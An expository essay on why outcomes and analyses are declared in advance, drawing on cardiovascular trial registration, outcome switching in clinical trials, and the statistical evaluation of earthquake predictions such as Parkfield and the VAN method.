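Readers need a registered plan because they cannot know every analysis the researcher tried, or would have tried had the data looked different. A follower of Keynes could correctly point out that a reader who did know all this would not need the plan. Someone who notices in last year's diary that their knee seemed to predict the weather has a hypothesis, possibly a correct one. But the diary cannot show how many other joints and kinds of weather they would have been just as pleased to find.

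## Heart trials before and after primary endpoints had to be declared

Drug trials offer a rough test of whether declaring an endpoint in advance changes results. In 2000 the US government opened the ClinicalTrials.gov registry, where researchers state a trial's primary endpoint. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 trials published before and after that year. All tested drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease in adults, received funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), and had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because investigators rarely leave them unpublished.

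Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. One trial in each period found harm, and the rest found no significant effect. If the underlying success rate had not changed, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were in the registry before publication.

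Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant positive effect on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If those twelve do not include the two successes, investigators free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results could have reported a benefit in 14 of the 25 trials (56%), almost exactly the earlier rate.

This is the most striking number in the study, but it shows only that the later investigators had the opportunity. Some of the twelve effects may be real, since a drug can improve cholesterol without preventing heart attacks. Others are probably chance findings, which any long list of outcomes produces.

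### What else changed around 2000

The registered trials were all published later than the unregistered ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused it, and they discuss several other possible explanations.

Placebo use was similar in the earlier trials (60%) and the later ones (64%), so a switch to comparing treatments with existing drugs, which is a harder test, does not explain why fewer later trials found a benefit. Industry money does not explain it either. Companies contributed funds or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but commercial influence would normally push results towards benefit.

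If investigators in the 1970s and 1980s left null results unpublished, the published record would overstate the early success rate. Kaplan and Irvin cite a publication rate of 97% for trials of this size, but that figure comes from an analysis of papers published after 2000, so it is weak evidence about earlier decades. Their own search found ten trials with no main paper. Even if all ten were early and null, the early success rate would be 17 in 40, or 43%, which is still about five times the later rate.

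The later treatments may have been worse, though Kaplan and Irvin doubt it because US regulators had already approved them on the strength of earlier trials. Approval doesn't rule this out, since a drug that lowers blood pressure may still fail to prevent deaths in a new group of patients. The questions that trials tested also became harder. The Hypertension Detection and Follow-up Program, published in 1979, tested whether organised treatment of high blood pressure saved lives. ACCORD-BP, published in 2010, tested whether pushing blood pressure below the usual target helped people with diabetes. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved between the two trials, leaving less for a new treatment to add. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this improvement could explain the trend.

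The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. A public funder that picks questions on which experts are divided should expect more null results.

A shift to tougher endpoints seems to explain little of the fall in the success rate. Many of the earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is easier to change than the number of heart attacks. By a count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, clinical events such as strokes or deaths were the primary outcome in 14 of the 30 earlier trials and 21 of the 25 later ones. But the success rate fell just as steeply among these trials alone, from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21. If the earlier trials had used the later mix of endpoints, with the same success rate for each kind, their overall rate would have dropped only from 57% to 52%.

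However, trials of hormone treatment reached different results with different endpoints. A 1995 trial found that oestrogen and progestin improved blood fats and blood pressure. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative trial, whose endpoint was coronary heart disease, found that the same two types of hormone were harmful.

Registration was also less precisely timed than "before and after" implies. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, and two of those were published in 2000. A registration filed mid-trial can still constrain investigators if they have not seen any results, but Kaplan and Irvin recorded only whether registration preceded publication.

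Death from any cause allows a partial check, because nobody can redefine it after seeing the data. It was the primary outcome in five of the earlier trials, three of which found a benefit, and in four of the later trials, none of which did. Nine trials are too few to settle much, and an investigator could still have chosen death as the primary outcome because the result was favorable. Still, this fall would be expected if the later treatments really did less good. Declared endpoints probably explain part of the drop from 57% to 8%, and harder questions and better ordinary care probably explain another part, but we can't work out the proportions from these 55 trials.

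### Results just above the threshold

A better comparison is between trials registered on time and trials from the same years registered late. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, compared these groups using 4,810 drug trials with results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers had registered 3,604 of them by the day the trial started and the other 1,206 later, in some cases after the trial had ended.

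Decker and Ottaviani converted the p-value of each test on a primary outcome into a z-score,

z = −Φ⁻¹(p/2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.96, and a smaller p-value becomes a larger z. Nothing about a drug's effect changes at 1.96, so if researchers report everything they find, results should be about as common just above that value as just below it. Among trials registered late, results were 54% more common just above. Among trials registered on time there was no significant jump.

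Trials registered on time were also more likely to be blinded and to have an independent committee monitoring the data. To allow for these differences, Decker and Ottaviani looked at results within 0.2 of the threshold. In late-registered trials, 63% of these results were significant, and the share was 8.6 percentage points lower in trials registered on time. Adjusting for blinding and the other features barely changed the gap. Comparing only trials by the same sponsor widened it to 10 to 12 points, though this estimate was less certain.

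Secondary outcomes had no jump at 1.96 in either group. They work rather like a negative control, because a company has little to gain from pushing them past that threshold. If late-registered trials had an unusual distribution of results for some innocent reason, it would probably have appeared in the secondary outcomes too.

The evidence has two weaknesses. When trials from the same sponsor are compared, the size of the gap depends on the width of the window around the threshold. The gap disappears within 0.1 of the threshold and shrinks to between 2 and 4 points within 0.3. Also, only 9.5% of the eligible trials had posted an exact p-value.

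The effect is also small. About a tenth of all the primary results lie within 0.2 of the threshold, so a gap of 8.6 points there amounts to less than one result in a hundred, which is far too little to explain the fall from 57% to 8%. The effect may have been larger in 1985, however, because investigators then had no registry, whereas late registrants did eventually register.

Registration on ClinicalTrials.gov may have a limited effect because it does not require a full analysis plan. Decker and Ottaviani cite Brodeur and colleagues' study of economics experiments, which found no benefit from registration alone but fewer signs of selective analysis in experiments with a complete plan.

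### One trial under eight definitions

The TRIGGER trial shows why detail matters. It compared two policies for transfusing patients with bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. Hospitals assigned to the liberal policy transfused patients whose haemoglobin fell below 10 grams per decilitre, while those assigned to the restrictive policy waited until it fell below 8. The main clinical outcome was "further bleeding".

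Kahan and Jairath (2018), in *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, reanalysed the data under eight definitions of that phrase. The definitions differed in whether they counted only bleeding that restarted (recurrent) or also bleeding that never stopped (persistent), whether a doctor had to see the blood directly or could also judge from symptoms, and whether counting ended when the patient left hospital or at day 28. An odds ratio below 1 means less further bleeding under the restrictive policy.

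| Bleeding counted | Evidence accepted | Period | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent and recurrent | Sight or symptoms | In hospital | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Persistent and recurrent | Sight or symptoms | 28 days | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent only | Sight or symptoms | 28 days | 0.58 | 0.007 |
| Persistent and recurrent | Sight only | In hospital | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Persistent and recurrent (TRIGGER's own) | Sight only | 28 days | 0.50 | 0.002 |
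| Recurrent only | Sight or symptoms | In hospital | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Recurrent only | Sight only | 28 days | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| Recurrent only | Sight only | In hospital | 0.23 | <0.001 |

Five of the eight results are significant. Someone could pick the last row to report a strong effect or the first to report none, and could defend either choice. One might argue that a transfusion policy has less chance to affect persistent bleeding, which is already under way at the end of the first examination, or that patients care about any bleeding, whenever it began. The largest effect, an odds ratio of 0.23, is based on only 17 patients who bled again, 14 under the liberal policy and 3 under the restrictive one.

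TRIGGER's investigators had specified their definition, and Kahan and Jairath do not suggest that they chose it to get a favourable result. A single reanalysis also can't show how often definitions matter this much. But investigators still have room to choose. *Definition, analysis, reporting, and interpretation of perioperative bleeding in randomized controlled trials* (2026) reviewed 115 recent trials with bleeding around surgery as the primary outcome and found that definitions and analyses still vary widely.

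### How endpoints change between registry and paper

Researchers can switch outcomes by leaving the registered primary endpoint out of the paper, demoting it to a secondary one, promoting a secondary endpoint, introducing a new one, or measuring the same endpoint at a different time. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) list these five forms in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, along with some that are harder to spot because the endpoint keeps its name. For example, a paper may use a different questionnaire, a new threshold for who counts as a responder, or an average score where the plan had the proportion of patients who improved.

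In the Coronary Drug Project, one of the early heart trials, the drugs did not reduce deaths over the original follow-up. In a longer, unplanned follow-up, the death rate was significantly lower among patients who had taken niacin. Kaplan and Irvin still counted the trial as null because the later result, though it may be true, did not come from the test the investigators had planned.

These changes are still common. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared papers in gastroenterology journals with the trials' first registry entries and found a different primary endpoint in 76 of 285 trials (27%). The most common difference was a changed time of measurement, in 32 of the 76. In *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, Pool, Ruiz del Portal Luyten and colleagues (2024) found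 changed primary endpoints in 222 of 466 publications (48%).

Results from smaller 2026 studies vary just as widely. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* reports a changed primary outcome in 8 of 45 trials (18%). It used the last registry update, so it misses any switch already entered in the registry. In *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, which covers exercise after knee replacement, only 4 of 13 trials registered in advance reported a single primary outcome that matched a single, unaltered one in the registry. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that pooled 89 articles and found that the primary outcome differed from the registered one in about a third of studies.

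A difference between registry and paper does not by itself show bias, because a measuring device may turn out to be unreliable, or a committee may advise a better endpoint before anyone has seen results. Pool and colleagues chose not to judge the reasons for the changes they found. Changes are stronger evidence of bias when most of them favour significant results, as in two studies that Prieto and colleagues describe. In a study of neurology journals, 54 of the 82 major discrepancies that could be assessed favoured significant results, and in an earlier study 19 of 23 did.

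They also describe an exception, a review of 600 stroke trials. The reviewers found a registry record or protocol for only 123 of the trials, and judged 89% of those free of any risk of this bias in the primary outcome.

Researchers often don't explain changes to their outcomes. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* (2026) examined non-randomised studies that track a health measure before and after a new policy. The researchers who ran those studies gave a reason for 56 of the 202 outcomes that differed between protocol and report.

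### What happened when someone told the journals

In late 2015, a group at Oxford tried to correct the record on clinical trials as they were published. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against each trial's protocol or registry entry from before it began. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that require authors to declare and explain any change to a trial's outcomes after it starts. The group counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the switch.

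Even so, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction letter. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without labeling them as new. Journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all of theirs online, and the *BMJ* issued a formal correction to one trial.

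Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They also cited lack of space and noted that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the Oxford group between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *JAMA* regarded errors in a registry entry as mainly a matter for those who run the registry.

The *Annals* editors raised a more serious objection, that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor or wrong. They wrote of pre-specification that "it is not an altar at which to worship". Plans can be wrong, but CONSORT lets researchers change them if they disclose the change, and only 6% of the new outcomes in *Annals* trials were disclosed as changes.

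Goldacre and colleagues analysed the trial teams' replies in a companion paper. One team complained that the group had counted each time point as a separate outcome, which turned two questionnaires given repeatedly over two years into 21 undeclared outcomes. Counting this way does make the misreporting look worse than it was, although a team can find a positive result by choosing among time points.

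PATHWAY-2, a trial of blood-pressure drugs, replied that it had published its analysis plan before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. This is a good defence against the charge of choosing outcomes for their results, since investigators can't favour a treatment effect they haven't seen, but the paper should still have reported the change. The registry also listed different outcomes in February and July 2015, and neither list matched the June protocol.

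These accounts come from one side of the dispute, and the group did not assess whether any switch changed a trial's conclusion. Its counts are easier to trust than its descriptions, because it posted its coding of every outcome online, where authors and editors who had good reason to look for mistakes could check it. Goldacre and colleagues acknowledge two errors among 756 discrepancies.

### Writing an endpoint that can fail

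A usable entry states the variable, the instrument or method that measures it, the time point, the statistic that summarises each group, and the analysis that compares the groups. Researchers often neglect the analysis. Kahan, Forbes and Cro (2019), in *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking*, cite reviews which found that 11–20% of trial protocols named no statistical model for the primary outcome and another 42% left out essential details of the model. Between 66% and 77% did not specify how missing data would be handled.

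The Pre-SPEC framework has five rules for planning an analysis. Researchers should fix the analysis before they recruit anyone, and name one analysis as primary. The plan should cover every aspect of that analysis, including at least which patients to include, the model, the variables to adjust for and how to handle missing data. It should be detailed enough for an outsider to run the analysis. If a choice has to depend on the data, the plan should give a rule that would lead any two people to the same choice. For example, the rule could be to fill in missing values by a stated method if more than 5% are missing, and otherwise to leave out patients with missing values.

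Kahan and colleagues apply the rules to a protocol that called for keeping certain adjustment variables if they proved "significant or quasi-significant". "Quasi-significant" has no fixed meaning, so the researchers could have run the analysis with and without those variables and kept the result they preferred. The rewritten version includes all the variables regardless of significance. It also gives the statistical code, which is a useful check because researchers who can't yet write the code still have decisions to make about the analysis.

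The bleeding trial can serve as an example. A vague entry would read:

> Primary outcome: further bleeding.

This leaves open all eight definitions in the table. If researchers can also choose whether to adjust for patients' characteristics, and between two ways of handling missing data, they have 32 possible analyses. A precise entry might read:

> The primary endpoint is the percentage of patients with further bleeding within 28 days of arriving at hospital. Further bleeding means bleeding that continues at the end of the first endoscopy or restarts after stopping, and it counts only if a doctor sees it directly during endoscopy, surgery or radiology. Two assessors who do not know the hospital's transfusion policy will review the records, and a third will settle disagreements. The primary analysis will include all patients with a known outcome at day 28, grouped by the policy assigned to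 their hospital. It will use logistic regression with generalised estimating equations, an exchangeable correlation within hospitals and robust standard errors, adjusted for age, shock, number of other illnesses and clotting disorders. It will report the odds ratio for the restrictive against the liberal policy, with a 95% confidence interval. The claim that the restrictive policy reduces further bleeding fails unless the whole interval lies below 1.

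The definition and the statistical model, which accounts for similarities between patients in the same hospital, come from TRIGGER. The starting point of the 28 days, the assessors and the rejection rule are additions for illustration. Even this entry could cause disagreement, for instance about how to count a patient who dies on day 3 without bleeding again. Kahan and Jairath concede that a completely unambiguous definition may be impossible, and they too suggest publishing the code that will turn the trial's database into the final outcome.

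The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials, replaces the 2010 version. Authors who follow it report where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025) also updated SPIRIT, the companion checklist for trial protocols, in *SPIRIT 2025 statement*.

According to the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the committee that oversees a trial should sign off the protocol before any patient is assigned to a treatment, but may sign off the full analysis plan as late as when the dataset closes. Each later version should record what changed, when and why. Pre-SPEC is stricter about the primary analysis, requiring it to be in the protocol before recruitment begins. The stricter rule is easier for outsiders to trust, since they usually can't tell who had seen which data by the time a dataset closed.

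A registry entry alone will seldom contain all this. US law lets researchers register up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, and they can edit the entry at any time. ClinicalTrials.gov displays the latest version but keeps every earlier one, so to see what the investigators originally promised, a reader has to open the history and look for the version dated before the trial began.

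## Earthquake predictions tested against fixed windows and matched alarms

Like a drug trial, an earthquake prediction needs an endpoint, which must specify a place, a range of magnitudes and a period of time. If the first few earthquakes are inconclusive, seismologists can only wait for more, so a single prediction can take decades to judge. It took decades to judge a prediction for Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966.

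### Parkfield

In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), Bakun and Lindh of the US Geological Survey forecast with 95% confidence that the next Parkfield earthquake would come before 1993. The gaps between the previous six averaged about 22 years, but the 1934 earthquake had come roughly ten years early. In their model, stress on the fault builds up at a constant rate until it reaches a fixed limit and the fault breaks, so an earthquake can never be late. A smaller shock nearby can occasionally make the fault break early, as they thought had happened in 1934.

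They therefore left out 1934 and fitted a straight line to the other five dates:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × n

where n is the earthquake's place in the sequence. The seventh earthquake falls at the start of 1988, and the 95% confidence interval extends 5.2 years on either side, to early 1993.

Most of that precision comes from leaving out 1934. The same calculation with all six dates gives 1983, plus or minus about 17 years. Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, estimated that a less contrived forecast would have put the chance of an earthquake between 1985 and the end of 1992 at about 60%, plus or minus 20 percentage points. Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, added that even if the earthquake came soon, simpler hypotheses that kept the 1934 shock would explain it better.

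Bakun and Lindh also expressed doubts in an endnote, where they called the significance of the 95% interval "extremely limited" because five dates are a very small sample. They also reported a different calculation, which gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by spring 1993, compared with 31% if earthquakes struck at random at the same average rate. The 95% figure became the famous one. According to Michael and Langbein (1993), in *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, this was the first earthquake prediction that the official national review council had approved.

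No such earthquake came before 1993. In 1994 the NEPEC Working Group, which the council had appointed to review the experiment, concluded in *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* that the model was too simple and that the original forecast should have allowed for the chance that it was wrong. The group put the probability of an earthquake at about 10% a year. It also said that it was a "misconception" that the experiment had failed because the time window had closed.

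That is a fair judgment of the instruments, since a dense network around the fault would be useful whenever the earthquake came, but it is less fair to apply it to the model, which did not allow for late earthquakes. A rejection rule written in 1985 could have separated these judgments by stating that a window without the predicted earthquake would count against the model, whatever happened to the instruments.

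The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004. NASA Earth Observatory wrote that, although it was more than a decade late, "its magnitude and behavior fulfilled the prediction". The magnitude was right, and the break stayed within the expected section of the fault. But CISN, California's seismic network, points out that the fault broke from southeast to northwest, the opposite direction to 1922, 1934 and 1966. There was also no foreshock of about magnitude 5 like those that came 17 minutes before the main shocks in 1934 and 1966. Calling the prediction fulfilled means dropping the date from the endpoint and overlooking some of the behaviour.

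Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, judged the prediction unsuccessful because no significant earthquake had occurred anywhere near Parkfield in the window. They did not accept the 2004 earthquake as a late success, since it differed in character from the one predicted and a simple null model would have led people to expect it. At the working group's own figure of 10% a year from the start of 1993, there was a 29% chance that the predicted earthquake would still not have happened by late September 2004, so an earthquake that late was unsurprising.

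They also argued that the forecast defined several important points too loosely to count as an earthquake prediction in the accepted sense. The magnitude, for one, could have been disputed. Bakun and Lindh expected a shock of about magnitude 6 but allowed that it might continue along the fault and grow to between 6.5 and 7, while Michael and Langbein later gave the range as 5.5 to 6. A magnitude 6.8 earthquake in 1990 would have been a success by Bakun and Lindh's account but a failure by Michael and Langbein's.

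Even a magnitude 6 earthquake that came on time would have been rather weak evidence for the model. If earthquakes at Parkfield were random, there was still a 31% chance of one in the window, so the test had only a 69% chance of rejecting the model. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, also mention Jackson and Kagan's suggestion that selecting earthquakes by magnitude made the sequence look less random than it was. By 1994, historians of the region's earthquakes had found ten more above magnitude 5.5 within 100 km of Parkfield.

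The experiment also aimed to give a warning a few days ahead. Small shocks or slow movements of the fault set off alerts at several levels, and the highest meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. Seismologists declared that level in October 1992 and again in November 1993, and no such earthquake followed. If the 37% was correct, there was a 40% chance of two misses in a row, so the misses are only weak evidence against the alerts.

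None of the instruments around Parkfield recorded anything clearly unusual before the 2004 earthquake. Bakun, one of the two original forecasters, and 18 colleagues concluded that "reliable short-term earthquake prediction still is not achievable". Their paper, *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard et al., 2005), recommended that seismologists work instead on predicting where the ground will shake hardest and how strongly.

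### The dispute over VAN

VAN, a group of physicists in Greece named after Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, issued earthquake predictions when it detected certain electrical signals in the ground. Everyone agreed that the Parkfield window had closed, but seismologists could not agree on how many earthquakes VAN had predicted. In 1996 the group's supporters and critics debated the matter in *Geophysical Research Letters*, focusing mostly on predictions from 1987 to 1989.

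Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, listed the requirements for testing an alarm method. Its proponents must specify numerically which observations trigger an alarm, and which times, places and magnitudes the alarm covers. They must also document all past alarms and supply complete lists of the earthquakes they did and did not predict. Jackson argued that VAN had not met the first two requirements, so there was no testable hypothesis yet.

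In Varotsos's reply to Jackson (1996), which has the same title, VAN maintained that it met both. It said it had published the tolerances for magnitude, distance and time beforehand for the large majority of its predictions, so nobody had to make subjective decisions afterward. Varotsos, Eftaxias and colleagues (1996), in *Basic principles for evaluating an earthquake prediction method*, cited four independent studies that had found a success rate far beyond chance. An earlier study by Mulargia and Gasperini had attributed the successes to chance, but VAN considered its statistics faulty.

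Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, tested the 1987–1989 predictions using VAN's latest rules. To confirm a prediction, an earthquake had to have a magnitude of at least 5 and within 0.7 of the predicted value. It also had to occur within 11 days of a single electrical signal, or within 22 days of a series of them. For a third kind of signal, VAN allowed a period "of the order of 1 month". The only earthquake that might have confirmed a prediction of 27 April 1987 came 32 days later. Kagan left that prediction out because the rule was too loose to determine whether the earthquake fell within the allowed period.

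The rules mentioned distance limits of both 30 km and 50 km without choosing between them. Kagan generously allowed 100 km and counted seven successes, spread over five of the 28 predictions. In Kagan's list, all seven earthquakes struck within 50 km of the predicted place, but only two of them within 30 km. Those two came 16 and 21 days after their predictions, so an 11-day limit would have excluded them as well. Depending on the limits, then, the same predictions had seven successes or none. (Tighter limits also reduce the number of successes expected by chance, so they do not automatically make a result less impressive.)

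Kagan estimated how many successes chance would produce by shuffling the times of the earthquakes, keeping their places and magnitudes, and recounting the successes. He did this a million times. The shuffles averaged 3.3 successes, and 3.6% of them gave seven or more, which would normally count as significant. But Kagan objected that VAN had adjusted its rules after seeing all the data and that the method had at least six adjustable parts, which in principle should disqualify any such result.

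VAN's reply doesn't fully answer Kagan's objection. VAN may well have published tolerances before most of its predictions, but the rules Kagan tested came from a 1996 paper about predictions made in the 1980s, and they did not fix the distance or one of the time limits. Some of VAN's supporters had more freedom. Kagan notes that one favourable study had granted an exception to the rules, and that another had varied the minimum magnitude, the alarm length and the earthquake catalogue.

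VAN's complaint about bad statistics was stronger. *Summary of the 5 Principles Suggested by Varotsos et al.* (1996) argues that the calculations used against VAN would reject even an ideal method. An example of Kagan's shows that a test can be that bad. Suppose five regions each have one alarm covering a tenth of the time, and every alarm succeeds. Four of the regions have one earthquake each, and the fifth has 21. An analyst who lumps the regions together expects 2.5 successes from the 25 earthquakes, finds five, and gets an unimpressive p-value of 11%. But the probability of catching the only earthquake in each of the four regions by chance is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

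Mulargia and Gasperini had also matched the alarms to earthquakes that came before them instead of after. The time before each alarm serves as a placebo window, because an earthquake cannot confirm a prediction made after it. The number of matches differed greatly between the two directions. Kagan suggested that VAN might have interpreted its electrical records differently in quiet and active periods, which was possible because it had no fixed procedure for reading them.

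### A simple rule that did as well

Earthquakes cluster. A large one is nearly always followed by aftershocks, and occasionally by a larger earthquake. Someone who issues an alarm after every strong earthquake will therefore have some successes without knowing anything about electrical signals. Five of VAN's seven successes came from late February 1987 or a three-week run of earthquakes in May and June 1988, so clustering was an obvious confound.

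Kagan first tried to remove it by deleting aftershocks and foreshocks from the catalogue, along with any VAN prediction that came within 11 days of the one before. A mild version of the procedure left six successes, with a p-value of 3.3%, and a stronger version left three, with a p-value of 35%. Seismologists have no standard way to remove aftershocks, so an analyst could have defended either result. Kagan advised agreeing on the procedure in advance.

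The other approach was to test how well clustering alone could predict earthquakes. Kagan issued an alarm after each of the 46 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, with longer and wider alarms for larger shocks. After a magnitude 5.5 earthquake, for example, the alarm lasted 33 days and extended 46 km. This rule also had seven successes, compared with an average of 2.2 in the shuffled data, giving a p-value of 0.4%. By that measure, it did better than VAN.

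Kagan's rule had an advantage of its own, since Kagan arrived at the final version "after brief experimentation" with two adjustable numbers. It also issued more alarms than VAN's 28 (43 if double predictions are counted separately). So it is not a strict matched schedule, and it doesn't prove that VAN's signals were worthless. Kagan accepted that a real connection might exist but thought it would have to be weak. But seven successes and a p-value of 3.6% are not evidence of such a connection, because someone using only the earthquake catalogue can do as well.

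### How shuffled times make a poor rule look good

Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, demonstrated this generally with a rule that is clearly not a discovery. After each earthquake of at least a chosen magnitude anywhere in the world, the rule predicts another at least as large within 50 km and 21 days.

Luen and Stark applied the rule to a global catalogue. The catalogue lists 2,013 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more between 2000 and 2004, so the rule issued 2,013 alarms. Counting every later shock of that size inside an alarm would give 320 successes, many of them ordinary aftershocks. They therefore counted an earthquake only if no larger one had struck within 50 km in the previous 21 days, which left 85 successes.

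Next they kept the 2,013 alarms fixed, shuffled the times of the earthquakes among the recorded places and magnitudes, and counted the successes. They repeated this 1,000 times. No shuffle produced more than 48 successes, so by the usual standard the rule had beaten chance, with a p-value below 0.001. They did the same for a higher magnitude threshold and for 2004 alone.

| Period | Minimum magnitude | Earthquakes (and alarms) | Successes | Most successes in 1,000 shuffles | p-value |
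|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5.5 | 445 | 30 | 28 | <0.001 |
| 2004 | 5.8 | 207 | 7 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.5 | 2,013 | 85 | 48 | <0.001 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.8 | 996 | 29 | 19 | <0.001 |

All four results are significant at the 5% level, although the rule misses about 95% of earthquakes and nearly all of its alarms are false. The null model is at fault because shuffling the times removes the tendency of earthquakes to follow one another closely. The real catalogue therefore contains many more close pairs than the shuffled ones, and the rule succeeds only on close pairs. The p-value correctly shows that earthquake times are not random, but seismologists already knew this.

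Shuffling also treats the alarms as independent of the earthquakes, although the rule issues an alarm because an earthquake has just happened. A different sequence of earthquakes would have produced different alarms. Luen and Stark compare this to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens one of three doors. People get the answer wrong when they forget that the host's choice depends on where the prize is.

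This kind of mistake also occurs outside seismology. The review *Seizure forecasting* describes a hypothetical device that warns of epileptic seizures at random times but always leaves a minimum gap between warnings. A researcher who tests the warnings against a Poisson process, in which gaps can be any length, will correctly reject that null model with enough data, even though the device can't predict seizures.

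### Three ways to build a matched schedule

Luen and Stark recommend keeping the observed earthquakes fixed and comparing the forecaster's alarms with those from a simple rule. How hard the rule is to beat depends on how much information it uses.

The easiest schedule to beat places the same number of alarms at random, with every location and date equally likely. Shi, Liu and Zhang used it in 2001 to assess official Chinese predictions for 1990–1998. They divided the country into 3,743 cells and gave the predictions a score, R, defined as

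R = (earthquake cells with an alarm ÷ all earthquake cells) − (quiet cells with an alarm ÷ all quiet cells)

An alarm in every cell scores 1 − 1 = 0, so a forecaster gains nothing by predicting earthquakes everywhere. But alarms based on a map of past earthquakes will usually score higher than alarms scattered evenly over the country, because most earthquakes happen where others have happened before.

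A schedule is harder to beat if it places more alarms where there have been more earthquakes. Shi and colleagues built this kind of schedule in two ways. In one, each cell had its own chance of an alarm, so the total varied from draw to draw. In the other, they fixed the total at the actual number of predictions, which makes it a proper matched schedule. To beat it, a forecaster needs to know something about timing, or something about location that isn't in the historical record.

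The hardest of the three uses recent earthquakes to trigger the comparison alarms. After each shock above some threshold, a computer tosses a biased coin and issues an alarm if it lands heads. Stark had used this rule to assess the VAN predictions. One can set the bias so that the rule issues as many alarms as the forecaster did, and give those alarms the same length and radius. A forecaster who beats this schedule has shown some skill beyond expecting aftershocks, which is what a method that claims to detect a new signal needs to show.

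The shifted calendars for the farmer's aching knee have the same weakness as the easier schedules, because a farmer who sends an alarm whenever it is already raining would easily beat them. The comparison alarms should also be allowed to use today's weather, since the farmer can see it.

Some methods do badly in the second kind of comparison. Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, examined a ten-year experiment in predicting Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. For each forecast, they plotted the share of earthquakes it missed against the share of space and time its alarms covered. Neither a pattern-recognition method nor the official national hazard map did significantly better than a simple model that only smooths the locations of past earthquakes.

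### A worked example

If the earthquakes are independent of one another and of the alarms, the calculation for a set of alarms requires only the number of earthquakes, the number that fell inside alarms, and the fraction of the period that the alarms covered. Kossobokov and colleagues used a version of it in 1999, when they reported predicting four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997.

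Suppose a forecaster issues ten alarms of seven days each for one region in one year, none of them overlapping. They cover 70 of 365 days, or 19.2%. Fifteen earthquakes occur, and six fall inside an alarm. If the alarms are worthless, each earthquake has a 19.2% chance of falling inside one, and the expected number is 2.9. The probability of six or more is

P = Σ C(15, k) × (70/365)ᵏ × (295/365)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 15

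where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k earthquakes out of 15. This gives 0.051, just short of the usual threshold.

The forecaster notices that a seventh earthquake struck a few hours after one of the alarms ended, and argues that "about a week" could reasonably mean eight days. Ten eight-day alarms cover 80 days, which raises the coverage to 21.9%. With seven successes, the p-value is then 0.029, which is still significant. Using the original coverage would wrongly give 0.014.

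Recomputing the coverage corrects for the longer alarms, but not for the forecaster's freedom to choose their length after seeing the earthquakes. With the length fixed in advance at seven days, worthless alarms give a p-value below 0.05 in 1.4% of years, because that takes seven successes. A forecaster who can pick whichever of seven, eight, nine or ten days works best triples that rate to 4.2%, even when recomputing the coverage each time. A published paper might show no sign of this choice except an alarm length of eight days.

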